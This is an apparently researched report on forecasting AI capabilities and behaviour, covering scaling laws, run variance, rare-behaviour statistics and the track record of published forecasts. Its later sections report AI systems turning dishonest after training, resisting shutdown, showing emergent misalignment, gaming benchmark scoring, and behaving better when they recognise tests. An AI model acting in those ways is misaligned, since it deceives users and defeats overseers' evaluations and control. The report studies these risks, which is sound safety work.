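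All 14 results fell inside Li and Liu's 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because checkpoints of one run share most of their error. The run had also crashed at about 15% of its planned length when Li and Liu scored the forecast, so their interval for the final loss, 1.85 to 2.46, was still untested. That interval was so wide that its upper part covered losses worse than the 2.25 the network had already reached.

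### From loss to task performance

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss, so developers also forecast test scores, usually through intermediate steps that each add error. Marin predicts how much probability a network will assign to the correct answers, then converts that into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' systems. The intermediate quantity is necessary because scores in small runs stay near chance even while the probability of the correct answer rises steadily.

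| Step | Error it adds |
|---|---|
| Computation to loss | Uncertain coefficients, the wrong formula, and scatter between runs |
| Loss to the probability of correct answers | The relation changes with the training data and with the text used to measure loss |
| Probability of correct answers to test score | The curve comes from other systems and may not suit the new one |
| Score after pretraining to score of the finished system | Further training and tools raise scores by an amount that pretraining does not determine |

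If a score rises by one point for every 0.01 drop in loss, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss causes an error of 2 points in the predicted score. Later steps in the forecast can add more error.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often the relation between loss and score is regular enough to extrapolate. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training data sets looked better. On the question-answering test CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one research group's runs but rose and then fell in another's. The two groups used the same training data, but their test formats differed and there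 were other small differences between their setups.

The figure of 39% probably understates what a well-equipped developer can do, because it counts every task equally, including those that the networks were too small to attempt. Better methods have also appeared since. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether and fit the score $Q$ directly to computation:

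$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

They first rescaled $Q$ for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. They trained networks of up to 17 billion weights, fitted the law to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 for a science quiz to 5.6 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found that the direct law extrapolated better than the two-step method, whose errors compound.

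A network can also learn the shape of the curve from past runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that predicts scores on 66 tasks from the earlier part of a run and from the losses on individual tokens. Its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a logistic formula. Li and Liu used TabPFN to predict the average score over ten benchmarks for networks with 750 million and 1 billion weights, based on the scores of networks with up to 530 million. The errors were 0.8 and 2.5 points. Almost all of the error at 1 billion was underestimation, with predictions 2.4 points too low on average. In an earlier version of the experiment, 84% of the scores at that size were higher than any in the data. Methods that learn from examples can have trouble predicting scores higher than any in those examples, which is what a frontier developer wants to predict.

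Outsiders cannot train a series of smaller versions of a developer's system. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) instead uses data from about 100 public systems. It finds that a few underlying abilities account for scores on many benchmarks, and that families of systems differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities. The method could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. It is most useful once pretraining is over and those simpler scores are available. Before then, forecasters also have to guess how efficiently the new family will turn computation into abilities.

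A small model may never solve a hard problem in one attempt, so developers can let it try many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) fits this success rate as a function of compute, of model size and data, or of the probability the model assigns to reference solutions, and finds that the number of attempts affects how accurately the law extrapolates. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a law of this kind to programming problems, with an average error of 2.8 points on held-out runs.

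### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent improvement in AI systems comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which has scaling laws of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate with an S-curve in the logarithm of computation. In the notation of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

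where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ sets the steepness and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the score is halfway between the two.

The ceiling, $A$, is the hardest parameter to estimate from early training results. Suppose $R_0$ is 20%, $A$ is 80% and $B$ is 0.5, and the developer has results from a quarter of $C_{\text{mid}}$ to four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Over that range the score rises from 40% to 60%, and a straight line on the logarithmic scale matches the S-curve to within 0.2 percentage points. At ten times the computation at the top of that range, the S-curve gives 72% and the line gives 77%. At a hundred times, the S-curve gives 77% and the line gives 93%.

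*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found the same ambiguity in real training. Both shapes fitted the observed scores well, and later results showed that the better shape varied between runs and between benchmarks. A developer who reports the fitted ceiling as a method's limit is therefore making a strong assumption about the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also tests its curves on problems like those used in training, so a good fit does not guarantee a good forecast for other tasks.

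### Variation between identical runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Two runs that differ only in these two ways produce different systems, and more accurate coefficients cannot help a forecaster predict the difference.

Loss varies little between repeated runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained networks of 300 million weights five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Varying either one alone produces nearly as much variation as varying both, so the two do not add up like independent errors. On curve A in the table above, lowering the loss by 0.008 takes about 10% more computation at the largest pilot and more than 20% more at a hundred times that size.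 This comparison assumes that the standard deviation stays the same as networks grow, which these experiments cannot show.

Averages over many benchmarks are also fairly stable from run to run. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs at 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.1 points for an average over ten tests, but those runs shared the first 90% of training. Scores on single benchmarks can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight runs at 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed.

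Fine-tuning can be noisier still. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error of a 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 points in either direction. Occasional runs also go badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 runs to an existing set of five, using models with 14 to 410 million weights. Most runs followed nearly the same course, but a few were clear outliers, so a normal distribution fitted to the typical runs would understate the risk of an outlier.

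Noise in the pilot runs also makes a scaling law's coefficients less accurate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks and found that scaling laws have larger errors when fitted to benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more during training.

A forecast of one test score has to combine several sources of error. Suppose uncertainty in the coefficients contributes a standard deviation of 2 points, the conversion from loss to score another 2, variation between runs 1, and the sampling of 1,000 questions 1.6. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 3.4 points, so the 95% prediction interval extends 6.7 points to each side of the forecast. An interval based on the coefficients alone would extend 3.9 points.

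Frontier developers are unlikely to train their largest system several times to measure how much its results vary, so they have to estimate that variation from smaller runs.

### Changes of method

Every scaling law describes one recipe, and developers rarely use exactly the same recipe twice. Across 25 data recipes in Li and Liu's experiments, size explained 97.6% of the variation in loss, so a law based on size alone would appear to fit very well. Among networks of the same size, however, the recipe explained 99.2% of the variation. TabPFN predicted the final loss of larger networks with an average error of 0.018 when it had examples of each recipe to learn from, and 0.112 when it had none.

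For a modest change, such as a new mixture of familiar data, the developer can estimate a variance from the effects of similar past changes, or rerun the pilots with the new recipe. Rerunning the pilots removes most of the problem if the benefit is the same at every size, but a forecast based on these small runs will be wrong if the benefit grows or shrinks with size.

Forecasters may have no past variance to use for a new kind of training. Before the first reasoning systems, they could not have learned from pretraining runs how much reinforcement learning would add. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining computation, instead of the average. This estimate accounts for known improvements after pretraining, but the best attainable performance rises when someone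 invents a better method. Forecasters can allow for such inventions only by judgment, and should state that allowance separately so that readers can see how much of the interval comes from data.

Li and Liu found that TabPFN's errors tended to be larger for runs less like those in its data, with a correlation of about 0.4. This correlation is too weak to set the width of an interval, but a developer can use it to judge which forecasts to distrust.

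### Developers' forecasts and safety margins

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contained an early public forecast of this kind. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on programming problems, using runs with a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The average improved smoothly, although performance on some individual problems fell before it rose as networks grew larger. Meta forecast Llama 3's test scores in two steps, first predicting the probability of correct answers from computation and then predicting scores from that probability.

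These forecasts mainly help developers plan a run and notice when it is going wrong. The safety concern is that the new system might have a dangerous capability before the developer has protections ready. Two early safety policies addressed this by scheduling tests according to increases in computation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed to test systems at every sixfold increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase as one trigger for a new assessment. Frequent testing keeps each extrapolation short. If the floor is known, a given error in the exponent causes 30% as much forecast error after a fourfold increase as after a hundredfold one.

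A developer that tests on a fixed schedule still needs a margin below the dangerous level, and the margin has to cover both the expected growth before the next test and the error in predicting it. Suppose a score typically rises by 8 points for each fourfold increase in computation, and the forecast has the standard deviation of 3.4 points from the example above. To keep the chance that the next system exceeds the dangerous level to 5%, the developer has to act when the current one is 13.6 points below it. If the margin covered only the error in the coefficients, it would be 11.3 points, and the chance would rise to 17%.

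Testing during the run can reduce the margin, because the early part of training is evidence about the rest. On Marin's seven largest runs, Li and Liu cut the average error in forecasting the remaining loss by 56% once they had seen the first 20% of training. However, the forecasts improved for only four of the runs and got worse for the other three.

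## Predicting behaviour after further training

An AI system's behaviour is what it tends to do, such as deceiving users, flattering them or refusing their requests, while its capability is what it can do. A system may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. Researchers usually measure a behaviour by the share of responses that show it.

Behaviour is harder to forecast than capability because it often has no trend to extend. Developers want every version to be more capable, but they train against many behaviours, and correcting one can change another. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a case at Anthropic in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the next version was more honest but resisted prompt injections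 (malicious instructions hidden in material the system reads) less well, probably because Anthropic had removed the training responsible for the dishonesty. A forecaster would have been wrong to expect dishonesty to keep rising or every behaviour to improve.

### Zero cases in 1,000 tests

The rate of a behaviour is often uncertain even before further training. Suppose a developer tests a system 1,000 times and never sees the behaviour. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3,000 cases per million uses.

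A plug-in forecast would set the rate to zero and predict that the behaviour will never occur. A Bayesian forecaster instead gives the rate a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $s$ cases in $n$ tests, the number of cases $K$ in the next $m$ tests follows a beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k) = \binom{m}{k}\,\frac{B(a+s+k,\; b+n-s+m-k)}{B(a+s,\; b+n-s)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With a flat prior ($a=b=1$) and no cases so far, the chance of seeing none in the next $m$ tests is

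$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

A second round of 1,000 tests on the same system therefore has a 50% chance of showing at least one case and a 12.5% chance of showing three or more. If a new version shows three cases where its predecessor showed none, that is weak evidence of a change. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one case is 99.9%.

The prior matters when there are no cases to learn from. With $a=b=\tfrac12$, another common choice, the chance of a second clean round is 71% instead of 50%. Both figures assume that the tests are independent. If the developer tried 100 prompts ten times each, and attempts at the same prompt always ended the same way, the 1,000 attempts would count as only 100 independent tests and the upper bound would be 3%.

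### Rare behaviour at a larger scale of use

A test with no cases still contains information about how close each prompt came to producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. They can calculate this from the probabilities the system assigns to words, or estimate it by sampling many responses. They then convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores

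$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent is divided by 1.5, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

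The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

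The method also worked for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the method's forecasts of how often a system prompt would do so were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated over up to three orders of magnitude but left uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the tested ones, and adversaries can break this assumption by adapting their requests. The most important limitation for forecasting across versions is that the method applies to the same system at a larger scale of use. Further training can change every elicitation probability, so the developer would have to measure them again on the new system.

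### Predicting a change from the training data

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (excessive flattery). *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that movement along such a direction can predict a change in behaviour. Measuring this movement requires access to the network's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

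Without that access, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, use the training data to predict whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) will significantly increase a bad behaviour, and by more than harmless fine-tuning does. They collected over 5,000 such questions from 17 AI systems, 32 data sets and 16 behaviours. An AI auditor reads the data and rates how strongly it pushes towards the behaviour and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the behaviour has emerged in other training runs and how often the system already shows it.

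They tested this forecaster on the five most capable systems and on data sets that had not been used to fit it. Its AUROC was 0.80, meaning that for a random pair of cases, one in which the behaviour increased and one in which it did not, there was an 80% chance that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.134. The behaviour increased in about 22% of cases, so a constant forecast of 22% would have scored 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs, ranked the cases almost as well, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than that of the constant forecast. The regression therefore helped mainly by producing better-calibrated probabilities.

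In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how far training for one trait shifts others. For each of 24 traits, they fine-tuned three systems on 50 examples, then measured all the other traits and compared the shifts with several predictors.

| Predictor of the shift in an untargeted trait | Rank correlation with the actual shift |
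|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two systems | 0.71 |
| Instructing the system to show the targeted trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Average shift when training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The system's forecast of its own shift | 0.24 |

The third row shows that much of the change did not depend on which trait the training targeted. In one system, Qwen3.5-9B, this general drift moved the system towards its pretrained-only version, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning can partly undo earlier training in good behaviour. Other effects were more specific to the trait. Training a system to cooperate made it comply with more harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation.

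The best predictor of how fine-tuning will change a system is how the same fine-tuning changes other systems, so a developer can run pilots on small networks. But this method may fail for the least expected effects. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 data sets that look ordinary but change an unrelated behaviour. When they trained five other systems on the data, 72% of the data sets had the same effect on all five. Among data sets whose effect none of three AI auditors had guessed, 53% did.

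People found these effects hard to predict too. Ye and colleagues gave 21 machine-learning researchers a list of eight behaviours and asked them to pick one that each data set caused. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many data sets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the data sets caused.

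A forecaster who already has a partial result can do better. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five systems to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so in others. The two rates follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. When they fitted the line to four systems and predicted the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe answers. Suppose $\alpha$ is −1, $\beta$ is 0.6 and a system gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The line then predicts 41% in the other domain. One system had a slope of only 0.16 for one pair of domains, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. With a slope of 0.16, the rate in the example would be 21%.

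Reinforcement learning can also change traits that the reward does not mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level $T$ of a fixed trait changes in one training step by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait and $\omega$ is how many times more probable the step makes that response. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes in internal features of a small system. But calculating $\omega$ requires the system as it is after the step, so Soubki and colleagues call the equation accounting and not a way to forecast a training run.

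One experiment shows how abruptly a system's behaviour after training can change with the training data. Researchers rewarded a system only for correct answers to four-option arithmetic questions, each of which included a hint from a user. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained system followed almost every wrong hint. When a quarter or fewer were correct, wrong hints had almost no effect. A forecaster who had seen results from only one of these ranges would have had little reason to expect the behaviour in the other.

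None of these methods gives a prediction interval for the size of a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the probability of an increase, and Hunter and colleagues give intervals only for their correlations. Hunter and colleagues also did each training run only once, so their data cannot show how much repeated runs would differ.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a system on a narrow fault makes it misbehave broadly. In the best-known case, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained systems to write insecure code and found that they also behaved harmfully in conversations unrelated to code.

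A forecaster who looked only at earlier versions would have missed this. Suppose five versions each showed no such behaviour in 1,000 tests. The beta-binomial forecast, treating them as one system with a constant rate, gives a 97% chance of at most one case in the next 1,000 tests. If the narrow training raised the rate to 10%, those tests would show about 100 cases. Allowing the rate to vary between versions would hardly help, because the earlier results contain no sign of variation and the forecast does not use the training data, which does contain a warning.

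Even a forecaster who reads the data can miss details that matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped sharply when the format changed from advice to coding, or the reverse, while the content stayed the same. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, the systems could become misaligned again.

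Repeated runs on the same data seem to differ less. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a measurement made before training to predict how training will shift responses to each test prompt. The slope relating the measurement to the shift differed by only a few per cent among three runs with different random seeds. However, a measurement for one training task predicted the effects of another nearly as well, so it mostly identified prompts whose responses shift easily. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found little difference between learning schedules, and misalignment usually rose steadily as training loss fell.

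These experiments used data already known to cause misalignment. Weaker effects can be less stable, and Ye and colleagues found that some of their data sets did not have the same effect when they repeated the training. Uncertainty about a planned run therefore seems to come more from the data than from the random seed, although three seeds are too few to rule out rare outliers.

A developer can also check for misalignment during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that tracks seven traits. In a test on 468 held-out checkpoints, it missed 1.84% of the misaligned cases.

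### When AI systems recognise tests

Behavioural tests have a source of measurement error that more testing does not reduce. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate is too low. Let $q$ be the share of tests it recognises, $r$ its rate of bad behaviour when it does not recognise a test, and $r'$ its rate when it does. The measured rate is

$$(1-q)\,r + q\,r'$$

Suppose $r$ is 1% in every version and $r'$ is zero. If recognition rises from 20% of tests to 90%, the measured rate falls eightfold, from 0.8% to 0.1%, even though behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. With 90% recognition, zero cases in 1,000 tests would leave an upper bound of about 3% for ordinary use, ten times the usual 0.3%.

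Recognising a test affects how a system behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, in which suppressing a system's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.

It is less certain whether recognition of tests grows with capability. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 claim that it follows a power law in network size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak growth in open systems. The AUROC for telling tests from real use rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, which trains a system to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within the same family. The best system reached 0.71, below a human baseline of 0.82.

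Those systems were small and open, so they are weak evidence about frontier systems. METR's *Notes* page summarises a study from November 2026 by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent systems were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This is good reason to expect this error to grow in tests of behaviour, and to doubt a steady improvement in measured behaviour unless the developer has also measured whether the system recognises the tests.

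### A proposal for forecasting across versions

A state-space model could in principle combine these sources of error. What follows is a proposal, and none of the works above has tested it. Let $\theta_v$ be the log-odds of the behaviour in version $v$ when the system does not recognise a test. Then

$$\theta_v = \theta_{v-1} + \beta^{\top} x_v + u_v$$
$$k_v \sim \text{Binomial}\big(n_v,\; (1-q_v)\,\sigma(\theta_v) + q_v\,r'_v\big)$$

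where $x_v$ describes the new training, $\beta$ its effects, $u_v$ the change that the description does not explain, and $k_v$ the number of cases in $n_v$ tests. The second equation replaces the normal measurement error of the Kalman filter, which would work badly for counts near zero. The model would be hierarchical, meaning that estimates of $\beta$ and of the size of $u_v$ for one developer or behaviour would draw on results from the others.

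The description $x_v$ would have to include deliberate corrections and pretraining data as well as fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and that later training weakened the effect without removing it. Chen and colleagues' auditor ratings could supply part of the fine-tuning description.

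The distribution of $u_v$ needs heavy tails to allow for surprises like emergent misalignment. Log-odds are a reasonable scale for $u_v$, because a shock of a given size then changes a small rate roughly in proportion to that rate. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern during training on neutral data, where the probabilities of naming particular animals moved irregularly and those that started higher fluctuated more.

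To fit the model, developers would have to run the same tests on every version and estimate $q_v$ separately, because a fall in measured bad behaviour could result from either a lower $\theta_v$ or a higher $q_v$. They would also need to repeat the same training several times, at least on small networks, to separate chance variation from the effects of the data.

Even then, the intervals would be wide. Suppose the current rate is known to be 1%, the new training has no expected effect, and $u_v$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% prediction interval for the next version's rate then runs from 0.14% to 6.7%. If the developer had to estimate that standard deviation from five earlier changes, the interval would run from 0.08% to 12%.

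## How forecast intervals have fared against outcomes

The simplest check on a set of prediction intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For 80% intervals, that share should be about 80%. A forecaster can avoid misses by making every interval extremely wide, so good intervals must also be sharp, meaning as narrow as possible while keeping the stated coverage.

### Scoring an interval

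The interval score combines the two. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; y-u)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the interval's width, and the other two are penalties for outcomes below or above the interval. For an 80% interval $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as ten units of width. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by ten times as much if the outcome is still above the limit. The added width equals the expected reduction in the penalty when there is a 10% chance of an outcome above the limit, which is where the top of a central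 80% interval belongs.

The worked example's one-year-ahead forecast had a median of 24 hours. Its standard deviation was 0.80 doublings if the forecaster allowed only for future noise, and 1.70 if they also included growth and measurement error. The table gives the scores for the two 80% intervals, in doublings.

| | Narrow interval (12 to 49 hours) | Wide interval (5 to 109 hours) |
|---|---|---|
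| Score if the outcome is 30 hours | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Score if the outcome is 96 hours | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Average score if the true standard deviation is 1.70 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Average score if the true standard deviation is 0.80 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

A narrow forecast interval scores better than a wide one when the outcome lands near the median, so one result can easily favour the worse forecaster. Over many outcomes, the interval that more accurately reflects the uncertainty scores better, whether it is narrow or wide.

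The probability integral transform is the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome $y$ falls, $F(y)$, where $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution. It uses the whole predictive distribution instead of only an interval's two limits. An outcome of 96 hours is at the 88th percentile of the wide forecast and above the 99th of the narrow one. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. They cluster at both ends if the intervals are too narrow, in the middle if they are too wide (as in the check of the four-axis capability model), and at one end if the forecasts are biased.

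### What ten outcomes can show

If a forecaster publishes ten 80% intervals whose true coverage is 80%, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that exactly eight intervals contain the outcome is only 30%. Anything from six to ten is unremarkable, with a probability of 97%. But an overconfident forecaster whose intervals cover only 60% of outcomes also gets six or more right 63% of the time. Telling the two forecasters apart reasonably reliably takes about 30 independent outcomes.

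AI outcomes are far from independent, because a single change in the pace of progress affects every benchmark. If the hits and misses have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, $n$ intervals contain about as much information on coverage as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten intervals and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 20% chance of missing all ten. Farmer and Lafond could pool thousands of hindcasts from 53 technologies, but the published AI forecasts that have come due are few and mostly concern the same two years. They are more useful as case studies of what went wrong than as a measurement of coverage.

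### A forecast of agent benchmarks from February 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the best benchmark scores. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from either training computation or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it to a score. That measure is either an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two systems' answers, or the first principal component of many benchmark scores, which is the single number that best summarises them.

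They tested the methods on 38 systems and six question-answering benchmarks. They sorted the systems by release date into four groups. To predict each group after the first, they fitted every method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for record-setting systems, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | From training computation | From release date |
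|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which forecasts from release date through Elo ratings, because those ratings were public for nearly all frontier systems. Some test periods in their backtest lasted only two months, while their forecasts reached a year or more ahead. The backtest measured the size of the errors but not how often the intervals contained the outcome.

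The paper's main forecast concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an AI system solves by writing a patch. For January 2026, the paper predicted a score of 87% for the best publicly reported set-up and 54% for a simple scaffold with little tuning (its introduction gives 85% and 55%). The gap reflected results at the time, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the paper's own scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

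The best score by January 2026 was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. The forecast of 87% was therefore six points too high. This is less than the method's typical error in the backtest, so noise alone could explain it. How people run the test can matter nearly as much. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) cites an Anthropic finding that changing the size of the virtual machine can move scores by six points, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that new scaffolding and higher token limits raised scores significantly in February 2026.

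The forecast for simple scaffolds did much worse. According to gu-log, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast, on a leaderboard that gives every system only a command line and a basic loop. Pimpale and colleagues had also expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a simple scaffold by 1 September 2026, so that forecast was at least 16 months too late.

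Part of the error may be that the forecast started too low, because Pimpale and colleagues stopped their scaffold after 50 messages and a different simple scaffold might have scored higher from the start. But the main cause was probably the shape of the trend, since nearly all their data came from systems that had improved through more pretraining, before developers trained systems to reason at length. A reasoning system can plan, test and retry without an elaborate scaffold. The forecast implied a gap of 33 points between the best and the simple set-ups, and the actual gap was 4. Pimpale and colleagues had warned in their abstract that ignoring this new kind of training might make the forecast too conservative.

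They did publish intervals for when scores would pass certain levels, using 10,000 bootstrap samples. For a score of 90% with the best set-up, the central date was around March 2026 and the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos had scored 93.9% by 28 May 2026, according to Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, so the outcome fell within the interval and close to the central date.

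### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours and a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. If the distribution was normal on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was 0.84 doublings. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time had a larger standard error, 0.90 doublings. Earlier systems also gave some information about the starting level, so a range this narrow was possible, but it left little room for uncertain growth and future noise.

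When Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in March, she put little weight on the exact estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and relied more on its results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it very plausible that AI systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

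The January forecast has been more accurate than she expected. Rough conversions from capability indices, including Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, mostly put the best public systems of late 2026 between 23 and 57 hours. That range falls between the 47th and 93rd percentiles of her original distribution and is entirely below her revised guess.

Direct measurement does not settle whether Cotra's forecast was accurate. Her median is well above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its existing tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the newest frontier systems as missing from the data as of October. It also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs initially counted as successes because the system had gamed the scoring. Kinniment and colleagues fitted horizons to a changed set of tasks in November, so their figures are not strictly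 comparable with Cotra's forecast.

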